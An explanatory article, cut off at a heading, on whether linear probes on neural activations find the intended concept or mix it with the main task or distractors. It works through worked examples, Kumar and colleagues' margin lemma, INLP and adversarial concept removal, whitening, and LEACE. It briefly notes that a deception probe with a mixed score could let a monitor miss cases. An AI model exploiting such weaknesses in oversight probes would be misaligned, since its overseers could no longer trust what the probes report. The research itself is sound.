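# Do linear probes find the intended concept or a mixture of it with other signals?

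## What a linear probe is and what it would mean for it to find a concept

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers fit to the internal activations of a trained neural network to predict some property of the network's input or behaviour. This property is the concept the probe is meant to detect, such as the tense of a verb, a person's gender, the truth of a statement, or whether a language model is deceiving its user. Fitting the probe changes only the probe's weights, not the network's. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the name and compared probes to thermometers measuring temperature at many places at once.

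Researchers have since drawn stronger conclusions from probes, for instance that a language model has a truth direction. High accuracy alone does not support such a conclusion, because a probe's score may also depend on the network's main task (what it learned or was prompted to do), the format of the dataset, or the wording of a prompt. Researchers need separate evidence to tell whether a probe finds the intended concept or a mixture of it with such signals.

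### Activations and the residual stream

A neural network processes its input in a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers called an activation. In a language model, every token (a word or piece of a word) has its own activation at every layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how these activations build up in a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. The model starts from a vector for the token. Each layer takes a linear map of the current vector as input and adds its output to that vector. The running sum, called the residual stream, has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

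All layers pass information through the same vector, so it can hold information about the word, the grammar, the topic and the coming output at once, and a probe receives all of it. The choice of coordinates is also arbitrary, because rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would not change the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore look for concepts along directions, meaning weighted combinations of coordinates.

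### Fitting a probe

Suppose that a made-up network turns each sentence into an activation of just two numbers, and that the concept is past tense.

| Sentence | Tense | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| The dogs barked | past | (3, 1) |
| The dog barked | past | (1, −1) |
| The dogs bark | present | (−1, 1) |
| The dog barks | present | (−3, −1) |

Changing a sentence from present to past adds (4, 0) to its activation, so tense has the direction (1, 0) in this network. Changing the subject from singular to plural adds (2, 2), so grammatical number has the direction (1, 1). Number is a distractor here, a source of variation in the activations other than the concept, which is tense.

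A probe consists of a weight vector w and an offset b. It gives an activation x the score w·x + b and predicts "past" when the score is positive. The probe direction is the direction of w in activation space. Training fits w and b to labelled examples, with y = +1 for past and y = −1 for present, and the researcher then tests the probe on examples left out of training.

| Objective | Formula | What it optimises | Direction in the example |
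|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic loss | minimise Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))) | It makes the correct labels as probable as possible. | tends to (1, −1) |
| Maximum margin | minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 | It puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. | (1, −1) |
| Least squares | minimise Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ − b)² | It brings the scores as close as possible to the labels. | (1, −1) |
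| Least squares with a ridge penalty | minimise Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖² | It does the same, at a price for large weights. | (4 + λ, −4) |
| Difference of means | w = μ₊ − μ₋ | It takes the line between the two class averages, with no search. | (1, 0) |

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations with and without the concept, and λ sets the strength of the ridge penalty. Alain and Bengio trained their probes with softmax and cross-entropy, which is equivalent to the logistic loss when there are two classes.

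Only the difference of means recovers the direction of tense. Logistic loss, maximum margin and plain least squares all give (1, −1), because a weight vector orthogonal to (1, 1) cancels the effect of number and separates the classes more cleanly. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) described the same tilt in probes for truth. They stressed that it occurs even when the distractor is uncorrelated with the label, as long as the directions of the concept and the distractor are not orthogonal. They proposed the difference of means as the estimate of the concept's direction. To classify data like the training data, they multiply this estimate by Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the within-class covariance, which tilts the decision boundary without changing the estimated direction.

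A ridge penalty moves the solution between these two answers. In the example, the probe direction lies about 27 degrees from the direction of tense with λ = 4 and about 6 degrees from it with λ = 36. For classes of equal size, a very large penalty always leads to the difference of means. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on the unpenalised logistic loss converges, though very slowly, to the maximum-margin direction whenever a linear boundary can separate the classes, which is almost always possible with more dimensions than examples. Judged by the resulting direction, logistic regression therefore belongs with maximum margin, although *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) groups maximum margin with difference of means as "geometry-oriented" and classifies logistic regression as "statistics-based".

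Besides accuracy, researchers often report AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC ignores the threshold, so a probe with an AUROC of 1 can still be right only half the time if its threshold is below every score. Every probe in the table has an AUROC of 1 on the four sentences, so AUROC does not distinguish their directions. When probes do differ in accuracy, the tilted ones tend to be more accurate. On statements labelled true or false, *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that logistic regression and maximum margin had the highest accuracies, while difference of means had reasonable but lower accuracy.

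### Four questions

An accurate probe invites at least four separate questions.

1. Is the concept decodable? That is, can a probe predict it from the activations?
2. Is the score mixed? That is, does the probe's output also change with something other than the concept?
3. Is the direction mixed? That is, does the probe direction differ from the direction in which the concept itself moves the activations?
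4. Does the network use the direction? That is, does its output depend on where the activation lies along it?

Tense is decodable in the example, but that does not settle the other three. The difference-of-means probe, scaled to w = (1, 0), points along the tense direction, but its score is mixed. It gives "The dogs barked" a score of 3 and "The dog barked" a score of 1, although both are in the past tense. A monitor with an alarm threshold of 2 would therefore miss the singular sentence. The least-squares probe, w = (0.5, −0.5), gives both past-tense sentences exactly 1 and both present-tense sentences exactly −1, so its score follows tense alone. However, its direction is mixed, lying 45 degrees away from the tense direction.

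A probe can predict tense well even if the network doesn't use tense to produce its output. Suppose the later layers depend only on the second coordinate, which they use to choose between "they" and "it" in the next sentence. Tense then has no effect on the output. An intervention can test this by changing the activations during a run and observing the output. Adding (1, 0) doesn't change the output. Adding (1, −1), the direction of the probe with the cleaner score, moves the output from "they" towards "it". A direction is intervention-faithful only if moving the activation along it changes the output as changing the concept should, so (1, −1) is not intervention-faithful for tense, because it changes the pronoun instead.

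The problem is worse when the distractor is also a confound, meaning it correlates with the concept's label in the probe's data. Suppose the training set contains only "The dogs barked" and "The dog barks", so the past-tense sentence is also the plural one. Difference of means gives the direction w = (3, 1), and so do the other objectives if gradient descent starts from zero weights. This probe still classifies all four sentences correctly, but it scores "The dogs barked" at 10 and "The dog barked" at 2. Both its score and its direction mix tense with number, and using difference of means does not prevent this.

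### Two early warnings

Probes first became popular in the study of language, and two warnings from that period still shape how researchers read them. One concerns the probe's own capacity to learn. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. For comparison, they built a control task that randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and keeps that tag for every occurrence of the word. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

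A linear probe reached 97.2 per cent accuracy on real tags and 71.2 per cent on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer was about as accurate on the real tags, at 97.3 per cent, but reached 92.8 per cent on the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. This is a good argument for linear probes, although 71.2 per cent on random tags means they still memorise a lot. Selectivity also changed the comparison between ELMo's layers. The second layer gave slightly lower accuracy than the first, at 96.6 per cent, but higher selectivity, at 31.4 points. Hewitt and Liang suggested that probes on the first layer rely more on the identity of the word, which is a good clue to its part of speech.

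*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task gives a word like "love" a single tag, when in real text it is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. The best model for the control task therefore only memorises each word's tag, and the task does not resemble language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy drops substantially when the activations come from a network with random weights, so the control score reflects the activations as well as the probe. Belinkov's critical review, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), adds that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to build them for properties of whole sentences, which would include truth and deception.

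A more basic limit is that random labels cannot reveal when a probe relies on a real signal other than the intended one. If every past-tense verb in a thousand sentences had a plural subject and every present-tense verb a singular one, a probe that responded only to number would predict tense perfectly, do poorly on random labels, and earn a high selectivity. High selectivity therefore shows only that the activations contain something that lines up with the label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, claims too much when it takes high selectivity to indicate that the network "genuinely encodes the target property".

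Researchers can design a better control when they know which confound to test for. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to separate activations that lead to a successful answer from those that do not, and a probe could score well from position alone. The control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other relationship between activations and labels. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by 0.284 AUROC on average for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Position therefore cannot fully explain the probes' scores, but the control does not rule out confounds that researchers have not identified.

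A probe can also find information that a model does not need for its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained some encoders only on pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help to distinguish the three answers. A probe for tense still reached 82.8 per cent accuracy on one of these encoders, compared with 82.9 per cent on an encoder of the same design trained on equally many unfiltered pairs. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Much of the tense information came from pretrained word vectors. When the encoders started from random word vectors instead, accuracy fell to roughly 63 per cent, again with little difference between filtered and unfiltered training.

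In a synthetic version, the task was to compare the first letters of two strings, and the researchers inserted an irrelevant "c" into half of the strings at random. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance, though less well in smaller networks. These probes had a hidden layer, so the figures do not apply directly to linear probes. Alain and Bengio had already seen something similar with linear probes. On handwritten digits, the random layers of an untrained network cut the probe's error from 8 to 2 per cent, even though the network had not learned to use anything. Later researchers tried to determine whether a network uses the information a probe finds by deleting a direction and measuring the effect on the main task, but this test has its own difficulties.

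### The linear representation hypothesis

Asking whether a direction is mixed assumes that the concept has a direction of its own. This assumption comes from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent high-level concepts as directions in their activation space. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) showed that the phrase had covered several claims, including that a linear function of the activation can measure a concept and that adding a vector can change it. The paper studies the last step of a language model, where the probability of a word grows with exp(λ·γ), λ is the vector for the context and γ is the vector for the word. If the differences γ("queen") − γ("king") and γ("woman") − γ("man") are parallel, their common direction measures gender, because the log-odds of "queen" against "king"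 are proportional to the dot product of λ and that direction. Changing gender generally requires a different vector. Adding this vector to λ must raise the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing any concept that can vary independently of gender, such as language or capitalisation, so it must be at right angles to the vectors that measure those concepts.

The tense example has the same structure. The vector that measures tense is (1, −1), and the vector that changes it is (1, 0), which is at right angles to (0, 1), the vector that measures number. A tilted probe can therefore measure a concept correctly and still be the wrong vector for changing it. A fitted probe may not even measure the concept correctly, because it picks up correlations in its data. Park and colleagues note that if French text were mostly about men, a probe for French could pick up gender as well.

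In LLaMA-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, they found a common direction for each of 26 concepts out of 27. Adding the gender vector made "queen" more likely relative to "king" without changing the odds of "King" over "king". Their theory does not cover the intermediate layers, where most probing takes place and the hypothesis is less settled. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates the claim that a network stores features linearly from the claim that a linear function can read them out, and *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) points to features that do not lie along a single dimension. No single probe direction could be correct for such a concept.

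## Gender and negation in text classifiers, and the proof that a probe can mix in the main task

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proved that a probe that maximises the margin can mix features of the main task into its direction, even when the concept has a direction of its own that would give perfect accuracy. Earlier critics had argued that a probe picks up correlated features when they make it more accurate, but here the main-task features bring no gain in accuracy.

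This work had a practical motive, since text classifiers often learn things their developers want them to ignore, such as the gender of a tweet's author or the negation words that happen to be common in contradictions. Several methods use a probe to find such a concept in the activations and then try to delete it. If the probe direction mixes the concept with features the main task needs, the deletion also damages the main task.

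### The assumptions

In one example, a network's main task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and a probe detects whether the second sentence contains a negation word such as "never". Kumar and colleagues divide the network's activation z into two blocks of coordinates, z = [z_m, z_p]. The concept features z_p are those that change when someone changes the concept in the input, here by adding or removing a negation word. All other features are main-task features, z_m. The concept's label y is +1 or −1, and the activations are centred on zero, so the probe needs no offset.

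A probe's margin is the distance from its boundary to the nearest training example, and its margin points are the examples at that distance. The proof makes three assumptions about the data.

1. The features are separate, so no coordinate belongs to both the concept and the main task.
2. The concept features are sufficient, meaning that some weight vector on z_p alone classifies every training example correctly.
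3. The main-task features separate the margin points. Take the maximum-margin probe among those that use only z_p (the "clean" probe). Some weight vector on z_m must also classify this probe's margin points correctly.

Lemma 3.1 states that, under these assumptions, the maximum-margin probe on the whole activation has non-zero weights on z_m.

The first two assumptions describe the easiest possible case for the probe. The third assumes a correlation between the concept and the main task, but it is a weak requirement because it applies only to the examples nearest the boundary (the margin points). The main-task features need not help predict the concept in the rest of the data. In a large activation space, the third assumption can even hold by chance. If the margin points' main-task features are linearly independent, some weight vector will separate the points whatever their labels are.

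### A worked example

Suppose each block has one coordinate. The first coordinate is positive for contradictions and negative for other sentence pairs. The second is positive when there is a negation word, and its size reflects how strongly the network represents the word's presence or absence.

| Negation | Activation (main task, concept) | Score of the clean probe | Score of the maximum-margin probe |
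|---|---|---|---|
| present | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.41 |
| present | (−1, 3) | 3 | 1.41 |
| absent | (−1, −1) | −1 | −1.41 |
| absent | (1, −3) | −3 | −1.41 |

Both probes have weight vectors of length 1, so the size of a score is the example's distance from the boundary. The clean probe, (0, 1), has a margin of 1, and its margin points are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). At both points the main-task feature has the same sign as the label, so the third assumption holds. The maximum-margin probe, (1, 1)/√2, lies 45 degrees from the clean probe and has a margin of 1.41. Both probes are 100 per cent accurate.

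Contradiction and negation are uncorrelated in this dataset, since the two labels agree in two pairs and disagree in the other two. The maximum-margin probe still tilts toward the main-task feature because the concept feature is weak where the labels agree and strong where they disagree. Adding the main-task feature evens out this difference, much as the probes for tense cancelled the effect of grammatical number, but it can hurt the probe on new combinations of the two features. For example, a pair at (−1, 1), which does not contradict and has a weakly registered negation word, gets a score of 1 from the clean probe but 0 from the maximum-margin probe, exactly on the boundary.

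### The proof

The proof starts from the clean probe and shows that a slight tilt towards the main task always increases the margin. Let w be the clean probe's weight vector, scaled so that y(w·z_p) equals 1 at the margin points and exceeds 1 everywhere else. Its margin is then 1/‖w‖. By the third assumption, there is a unit vector ε such that y(ε·z_m) is positive at every margin point. For any α between 0 and 1, define a tilted probe:

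c_α(z) = α(w·z_p) + ‖w‖√(1 − α²)(ε·z_m)

The tilted probe's weight vector has squared length α²‖w‖² + (1 − α²)‖w‖² = ‖w‖², the same as the clean probe's. The tilted probe therefore has a larger margin than the clean one if y·c_α(z) exceeds 1 for every training example.

At a margin point, write β for y(ε·z_m), which is positive. The requirement is α + ‖w‖√(1 − α²)β > 1. Moving α to the right, squaring both sides and dividing by 1 − α gives ‖w‖²β²(1 + α) > 1 − α, which rearranges to:

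α > (1 − ‖w‖²β²) / (1 + ‖w‖²β²)

The right-hand side is less than 1, so every α close enough to 1 satisfies the requirement.

For any other example, the clean score y(w·z_p) is greater than 1. As α approaches 1, α times the clean score approaches the clean score, and the main-task term, which may be negative, shrinks to zero because its factor √(1 − α²) does. Their sum is therefore also greater than 1 for every α close enough to 1.

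Since there are finitely many examples, a single α below 1 works for all of them, and the resulting probe has a larger margin than the clean one. The clean probe has the largest margin possible without main-task features, so the maximum-margin probe must give those features some weight.

A small tilt increases the margin because it barely reduces the concept term. With α = 0.99, that term shrinks by 1 per cent, while the main-task term enters with a factor of 0.14. In the worked example, this moves the near points from a distance of 1 to 1.13 and the far points from 3 to 2.83. Further tilting increases the margin until α = 0.71, where all four points are at a distance of 1.41. Beyond that, the original far points become the nearest.

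Kumar and colleagues also prove that the third assumption is necessary as well as sufficient when the concept has a single feature. A maximum-margin probe that gives weight to the main task must give less weight to the concept than the clean probe does, because its weight vector's norm is no larger than the clean probe's. The concept term is then less than 1 at every clean margin point, and the main-task term can make up the difference only if it separates those points. Balancing the main task among the examples nearest the boundary would therefore protect such a probe. For example, if the four activations were (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), the maximum-margin probe would be (0, 1).

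The lemma guarantees only that the main-task weights are nonzero, so they may be tiny. If the main-task coordinate in the worked example were a hundred times smaller, the tilt would be about 0.6 degrees instead of 45. Experiments are needed to determine whether the mixing matters in practice.

### What a tilted probe does to concept removal

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative null-space projection (INLP), a method for removing a concept from activations. INLP trains a linear probe for the concept, then projects every activation onto the probe's null space, the set of vectors whose dot product with the probe's weight vector is zero. If ŵ is the weight vector scaled to length 1, the projection replaces each activation z with z − (ŵ·z)ŵ. INLP then trains a new probe on the projected activations and repeats these steps until linear probes can no longer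 predict the concept.

In the worked example, projecting with the clean probe (0, 1) would turn an activation (m, c) into (m, 0). This removes negation and leaves the main task untouched. Projecting with the maximum-margin probe gives something else:

(m, c) → ((m − c)/2, (c − m)/2)

After the projection, the first coordinate, which used to hold only the main-task feature, depends on both features. Suppose the network classifies a pair as a contradiction whenever the first coordinate is positive. Negation then had no influence on its answer before the projection, but the projection, which was meant to remove that influence, introduces it. A contradiction without negation at (1, −3) now has a first coordinate of 2 and is still classified correctly, while a contradiction with a strongly registered negation word at (1, 3) now has a first coordinate of −1 and is misclassified.

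Some of the damage cannot be undone, because the pairs at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both land on (0, 0), where no later classifier can distinguish the contradiction from the other pair. All activations now lie on a single line. The point (−1, 3) has moved to (−2, 2) and (1, −3) to (2, −2), so a probe can still partly predict negation from the position along this line. A second step of INLP therefore removes the line as well, which leaves zero for every input.

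Theorem 3.2 gives the general version. Let ŵ_m and ŵ_p be the parts of ŵ that act on the main-task and concept features. The first step of INLP changes the main-task features to:

z_m − (ŵ_m·z_m + ŵ_p·z_p)ŵ_m

If both parts of ŵ are non-zero, the new main-task features depend on the concept and the new concept features depend on the main task. If ŵ_p is zero, the step damages the main-task features and leaves the concept intact, though Kumar and colleagues consider this case very unlikely. Later steps cannot undo the damage, because a projection has no inverse. The theorem also shows that activations keep shrinking as long as each new probe's direction lies outside the span of the earlier ones, so enough steps can reduce them to zero. This last result is less informative, since it would also hold for a long series of projections along clean directions.

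A parallel result covers adversarial removal, which trains a network and a probe against each other. The probe learns to predict the concept, while the network learns to do its main task and make the probe fail. Theorem 3.3 considers a trainable linear layer on top of frozen, separate features. An ideal layer passes on no concept features, but there is another layer that passes on a few of them, gives the main task a larger margin and leaves the probe's accuracy unchanged. We therefore cannot tell from the probe's accuracy which layer training has found. Under further assumptions, the flawed layer also does better on the combined objective, so training would move away from the ideal one. The main assumptions are that the concept and main-task labels agree at the main task's margin points and that the concept features are sufficiently informative about the main task there.

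### Experiments on sentence pairs and tweets

The theorems describe idealised data, so Kumar and colleagues tested both removal methods on three real datasets and a synthetic one.

| Dataset | Main task | Concept to remove |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | whether the second sentence contradicts the first | negation words in the second sentence |
| Twitter-PAN16 | whether a tweet mentions another user | the author's gender |
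| Twitter-AAE | whether a tweet's sentiment is positive or negative | the author's race |
| Synthetic-Text | whether a text contains number words | the length of the text |

The race labels are estimated from a tweet's wording and location, so they already partly reflect the text itself. For the real datasets, the researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, and repeated the tests with BERT, a similar model. For the synthetic texts, they added up pretrained word vectors. They made a text longer by adding the word "pad" ten times, which changed the concept, text length, without affecting the main task.

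They controlled the correlation between concept and main task with κ, the share of examples in which the two labels agree. At κ = 0.5 the labels are unrelated, and at κ = 1 they always agree. The researchers set κ by changing the number of examples in which the labels agreed or disagreed.

The main test was whether INLP would leave a classifier unchanged if the classifier did not use the concept. Following Ravichander and colleagues, the researchers trained each main-task classifier on examples that all had the same value of the concept, such as sentence pairs without negation words or tweets by women. The concept could not help such a classifier, so removing it should not affect accuracy. They then froze the classifier and ran INLP on datasets with different values of κ.

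On MultiNLI, accuracy nonetheless fell to 50 per cent, the level of guessing, at every κ above 0.5. On the two Twitter datasets, it fell below 60 per cent. On the synthetic texts, it eventually reached 50 per cent at every κ, including 0.5, and fell faster when the correlation was higher. Retraining the final classifier after every projection reduced the drop, but at κ above 0.8 accuracy still fell by more than 20 per cent on the three datasets shown (the synthetic texts, MultiNLI and Twitter-AAE). The theorem's last part suggests that the activations shrink to zero, but those of the real networks did not. Kumar and colleagues think this is because the activations also contain features unrelated to the concept's label, which INLP leaves in place.

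Stopping INLP as soon as main-task accuracy starts to fall can still leave a classifier that depends on the concept more than it did before the removal, as happened with the (1, 3) sentence pair in the worked example. On the synthetic texts, the researchers measured this dependence by changing a text's length and recording how much the classifier's predicted probability changed. At κ = 0.8, the classifier was almost insensitive to length at the start. Accuracy dropped around the seventh step of INLP, and by then changing the length shifted the probability by about 25 per cent. With retraining after each step, the shift was still about 10 per cent when accuracy first dropped.

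These results also undermine amnesic probing, a method that deletes a concept with INLP and takes a drop in main-task accuracy as evidence that the network used the concept. Here accuracy dropped even though the classifiers did not use it.

### The spuriousness score

It is rarely possible to change a concept in real text as cleanly as the length of a synthetic one. Kumar and colleagues therefore proposed a score based on accuracy. They call the examples in which the concept and main-task labels agree the majority group, and those in which they disagree the minority group. A classifier that relies on the concept should do badly on the minority group. The spuriousness score of a classifier f is:

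ψ(f) = |1 − Acc_f(minority) / Acc*(minority)|

Here Acc* is the accuracy of a clean classifier, which is trained only on examples that share the same concept value. If the clean classifier were right on 90 per cent of the minority group and f on 72 per cent, f would have a score of 0.2. For a probe, the two labels swap roles, so the clean probe is trained only on examples that share the same main-task label.

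On the synthetic texts, the score of INLP's probes rose close to 1 within the first steps at every κ, which means the probes misclassified nearly every minority example. They were almost certainly predicting the main-task label, which is the opposite of the concept's label in that group.

The score's weakness is that it counts any loss of accuracy as reliance on the concept. If the clean classifier were perfect, a classifier that guessed at random and was right half the time would score 0.5 without using the concept. This matters after INLP, which can destroy main-task features without making the classifier depend on the concept. In the adversarial experiments on synthetic text, the score still correlated with the direct measure based on changing the length, at 0.83 when 10 per cent of the labels were wrong and 0.95 when 30 per cent were. The reported p-values imply that each correlation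 rests on only about six data points.

Adversarial removal also did poorly by this score. On MultiNLI, it reduced the classifier's reliance on negation, but a substantial part remained. The adversarial probe's accuracy fell only to about κ, not to 50 per cent. Because the main-task features alone predict the concept's label with an accuracy of κ, the probe would score about κ even after perfect removal, so its accuracy could not show that some reliance remained. On the Twitter datasets, adversarial training did not significantly reduce the reliance. It also made clean classifiers rely on the concept, both on MultiNLI and on synthetic text with noisy labels.

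The synthetic results are more mixed than the theorem might suggest. Adversarial training introduced a reliance on length only when 10 or 30 per cent of the labels were wrong, not when the labels were noise-free. Increasing dropout, a form of regularisation that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, reduced the effect.

### Whether the experiments confirm the lemma

The experiments support the paper's warning about concept removal, but most of them do not test the lemma's strong claim. The lemma assumes that the concept's own features are sufficient to predict it. In the clean classifiers for real text, those features seem to have been missing. At κ = 0.5, the first probe reached only about 50 per cent accuracy, which Kumar and colleagues took as a sign that the activations contained no features of the concept. However, the probe trained for just one pass over the data,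 so it might have missed them. At higher values of κ, the probe's accuracy rose in proportion to κ, as it would if the probe were using only main-task features. If so, INLP had only those features to remove in these tests.

That serious failure has an ordinary cause, a confound in the probe's data. The worked example can separate the effect of confounding from that of maximum margin. If the pairs in which the labels agree were four times as common as the others, κ would be 0.8. The average activation with negation would be (0.6, 1.4), and the difference of means would tilt 23 degrees towards the main task. The maximum-margin probe would stay at 45 degrees, because it doesn't depend on how often each point occurs. Both kinds of probe therefore mix in the main task when κ is high, and the tilt of the maximum-margin probe can be distinguished from ordinary confounding only at κ = 0.5. On the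 real datasets, the classifiers escaped the collapse at exactly this value.

The synthetic texts match the lemma's conditions more closely, because both tasks can reach 100 per cent accuracy from their own features. The collapse occurred in these texts even at κ = 0.5. But INLP ran for 20 steps, and a long run can remove the main-task features for reasons other than mixing. The early jump in the probes' spuriousness score is better evidence that the first projections were mixed.

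### How far the lemma depends on maximum margin

The proof applies to maximum-margin training, but most researchers fit probes with the logistic loss. Kumar and colleagues rely on Soudry and colleagues' result that, on separable data, the two methods give the same direction in the limit of infinite training. Convergence is slow in the worked example. Starting from zero weights, the first step of gradient descent follows the difference of means, (0, 1), which is clean. With a step size of 1 on the average loss, the probe has tilted by about 17 degrees after ten steps, 31 degrees after a thousand and 37 degrees after a million. A briefly trained probe can therefore have a much cleaner direction than the limit in the lemma.

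The experiments were far from that limit, since the probes used the logistic loss and trained for one pass over the data before each projection, or ten passes on the synthetic texts. The failures therefore do not require a maximum-margin probe, and the lemma may not explain them. The paper's main text refers to further tests of the loss function and regularisation, but the appendix it cites varies only label noise and dropout. INLP failed on the synthetic texts even when 30 per cent of the labels were wrong, which violates the second assumption.

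Kumar and colleagues list the assumption of a frozen representation as a limitation of their theory. This hardly affects the lemma about probes, but it matters for the results on main-task classifiers and adversarial removal, where the whole network usually keeps training in practice.

Later papers disagree about how much margin maximisation explains classifiers' reliance on shortcuts. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) studied a linear task with one feature that always predicts the label and a shortcut that usually does. It attributed the reliance on the shortcut to margin maximisation and recommended uniform margins, which put every example at the same distance from the boundary. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that networks trained with squared error also rely on shortcuts, and concluded that maximum margin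 is not the only cause.

The worked example supports the second view. The 45-degree probe already has uniform margins, since all four examples are 1.41 from its boundary, and least squares gives the same direction. Uniform margins lead to a clean probe only if the concept feature is equally strong in every example. When its strength varies with the main task, a probe needs the main-task feature to make the margins uniform.

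*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) explains which features a maximum-margin probe tends to rely on. Whitening rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. In whitened coordinates, the quantity that maximum margin minimises becomes Σ v_k²/λ_k, where v_k is the probe's weight on the k-th coordinate and λ_k is the original variance in that direction. Weight on a high-variance direction adds little to this sum, so the probe will rely on the unwanted feature if that feature varies a lot. A ridge penalty adds a multiple of the same sum to the loss, so it has the same bias. This bias helps in the worked example, where the concept feature varies more than the main-task feature and a ridge penalty moves the least-squares probe back towards the clean direction. With a large distractor and a faint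 concept, the penalty would move the probe away from that direction.

Holstege and colleagues propose whitening the activations before fitting the probe. They tested this on synthetic data in which an unwanted feature, five times as large as the wanted one, matched the label in 90 per cent of the training examples. Whitening gave almost perfect accuracy when there were fewer noise dimensions than examples, and still helped when there were more. It does not remove the mixing completely. For the case with more noise dimensions than examples, they derive the weights that a whitened probe approaches as the dataset grows. With the experiment's settings, the unwanted feature would contribute about 2 per cent as much to the score as the wanted one.

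On real data, the benefit of whitening depended on the concept. The probes here predicted the main label, with the unwanted attribute as the distractor, the reverse of Kumar and colleagues' probes for negation. For bird photographs in which the species correlates with the background, whitening raised accuracy on the worst-performing group by 13.5 points. For MultiNLI, with negation words as the unwanted attribute, it made no significant difference. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a high-variance feature and that a classifier may need negation to recognise what follows from a sentence. Whitening would not help in the worked example either, because it favours uniform margins and the 45-degree probe already has them.

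### Separating the concept from the main task

Some of the same researchers had earlier repeated the clean-classifier test with MultiNLI and BERT in *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2023). They chose a simpler concept, two exclamation marks at the end of the second sentence, and trained the classifier only on pairs without the marks. INLP again reduced the classifier's accuracy more as the correlation increased. Two newer methods did the same, including a closed-form erasure method that guarantees that no linear classifier can predict the concept afterwards. The problem is therefore not limited to INLP's repeated projections.

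Their remedy is to fit two probes at once, one for the concept and one for the main task, and require the two directions to be at right angles. In the worked example, tilting the concept probe towards the main-task axis would also tilt the main-task probe and reduce its margin. The method also runs statistical tests on each direction, and assigns a direction to the concept only if it predicts the concept better than it predicts the main task. In the clean-classifier test, only this method caused no loss of accuracy.

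The remedy needs labels for the main task and assumes that the two sets of features are orthogonal, or at least that orthogonal parts of them carry enough information. This assumption may fail in language models. When Holstege and colleagues trained classifiers on correlated data and tested them on uncorrelated data, their method beat the other methods on images but only matched the best of them on text. They suspect that fine-tuning had made the two concepts overlap in BERT's activations.

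In an online comment, Ravfogel, the first author of INLP, defended such methods as effective in practice, while citing Kumar and colleagues on the limits of identifying concepts linearly. Ravfogel also noted that INLP has to remove many dimensions even to hide a concept in its own training data. If each probe found the whole of a one-dimensional concept and nothing else, a single projection would be enough to hide it.

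Kumar and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a removal method first check that it leaves a clean classifier unchanged. They also suggest avoiding probes where possible. Researchers can instead write pairs of texts that differ only in the concept and train the network to give both the same representation. This protects the main-task features by construction, but it works only as well as the pairs cover the ways the concept can appear in text.

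## Removing gender from biographies while keeping profession

Kumar and colleagues showed that INLP can ruin performance on the main task while removing a concept, but they did not show that every removal method has to. Researchers often test newer methods on Bias in Bios, a dataset of short biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues released in 2019. Each biography is labeled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. Some professions are mostly male and others mostly female, so a method that removes gender could easily remove some information about profession too.

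*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) erases a concept with a single formula instead of INLP's series of probes. The formula makes the smallest change to the activations that prevents any linear probe from predicting the concept better than a constant guess.

### When no linear probe can beat a constant guess

The formula is based on a theorem that a linear probe cannot achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, whatever convex loss is used, if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the concept.

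Suppose first that all classes have the same average activation. A linear probe's average score in a class is its score at the class's average activation, so its average score is the same in every class. With a convex loss, replacing every score in a class with the class's average score cannot raise the expected loss. Here that replacement gives every biography the same score, so a constant guess does at least as well as the probe.

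For the converse, take two classes labelled z = 0 and z = 1 and the logistic loss. The best constant guess gives everyone the probability π, the share of examples with z = 1. At that point the slope of the expected loss with respect to the probe's weights is:

E[(π − z)x] = −Cov(x, z) = −π(1 − π)(μ₁ − μ₀)

If the averages μ₁ and μ₀ differ, the slope is not zero, so a small step along the difference of means gives a better prediction than the constant guess.

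### Deriving the projection

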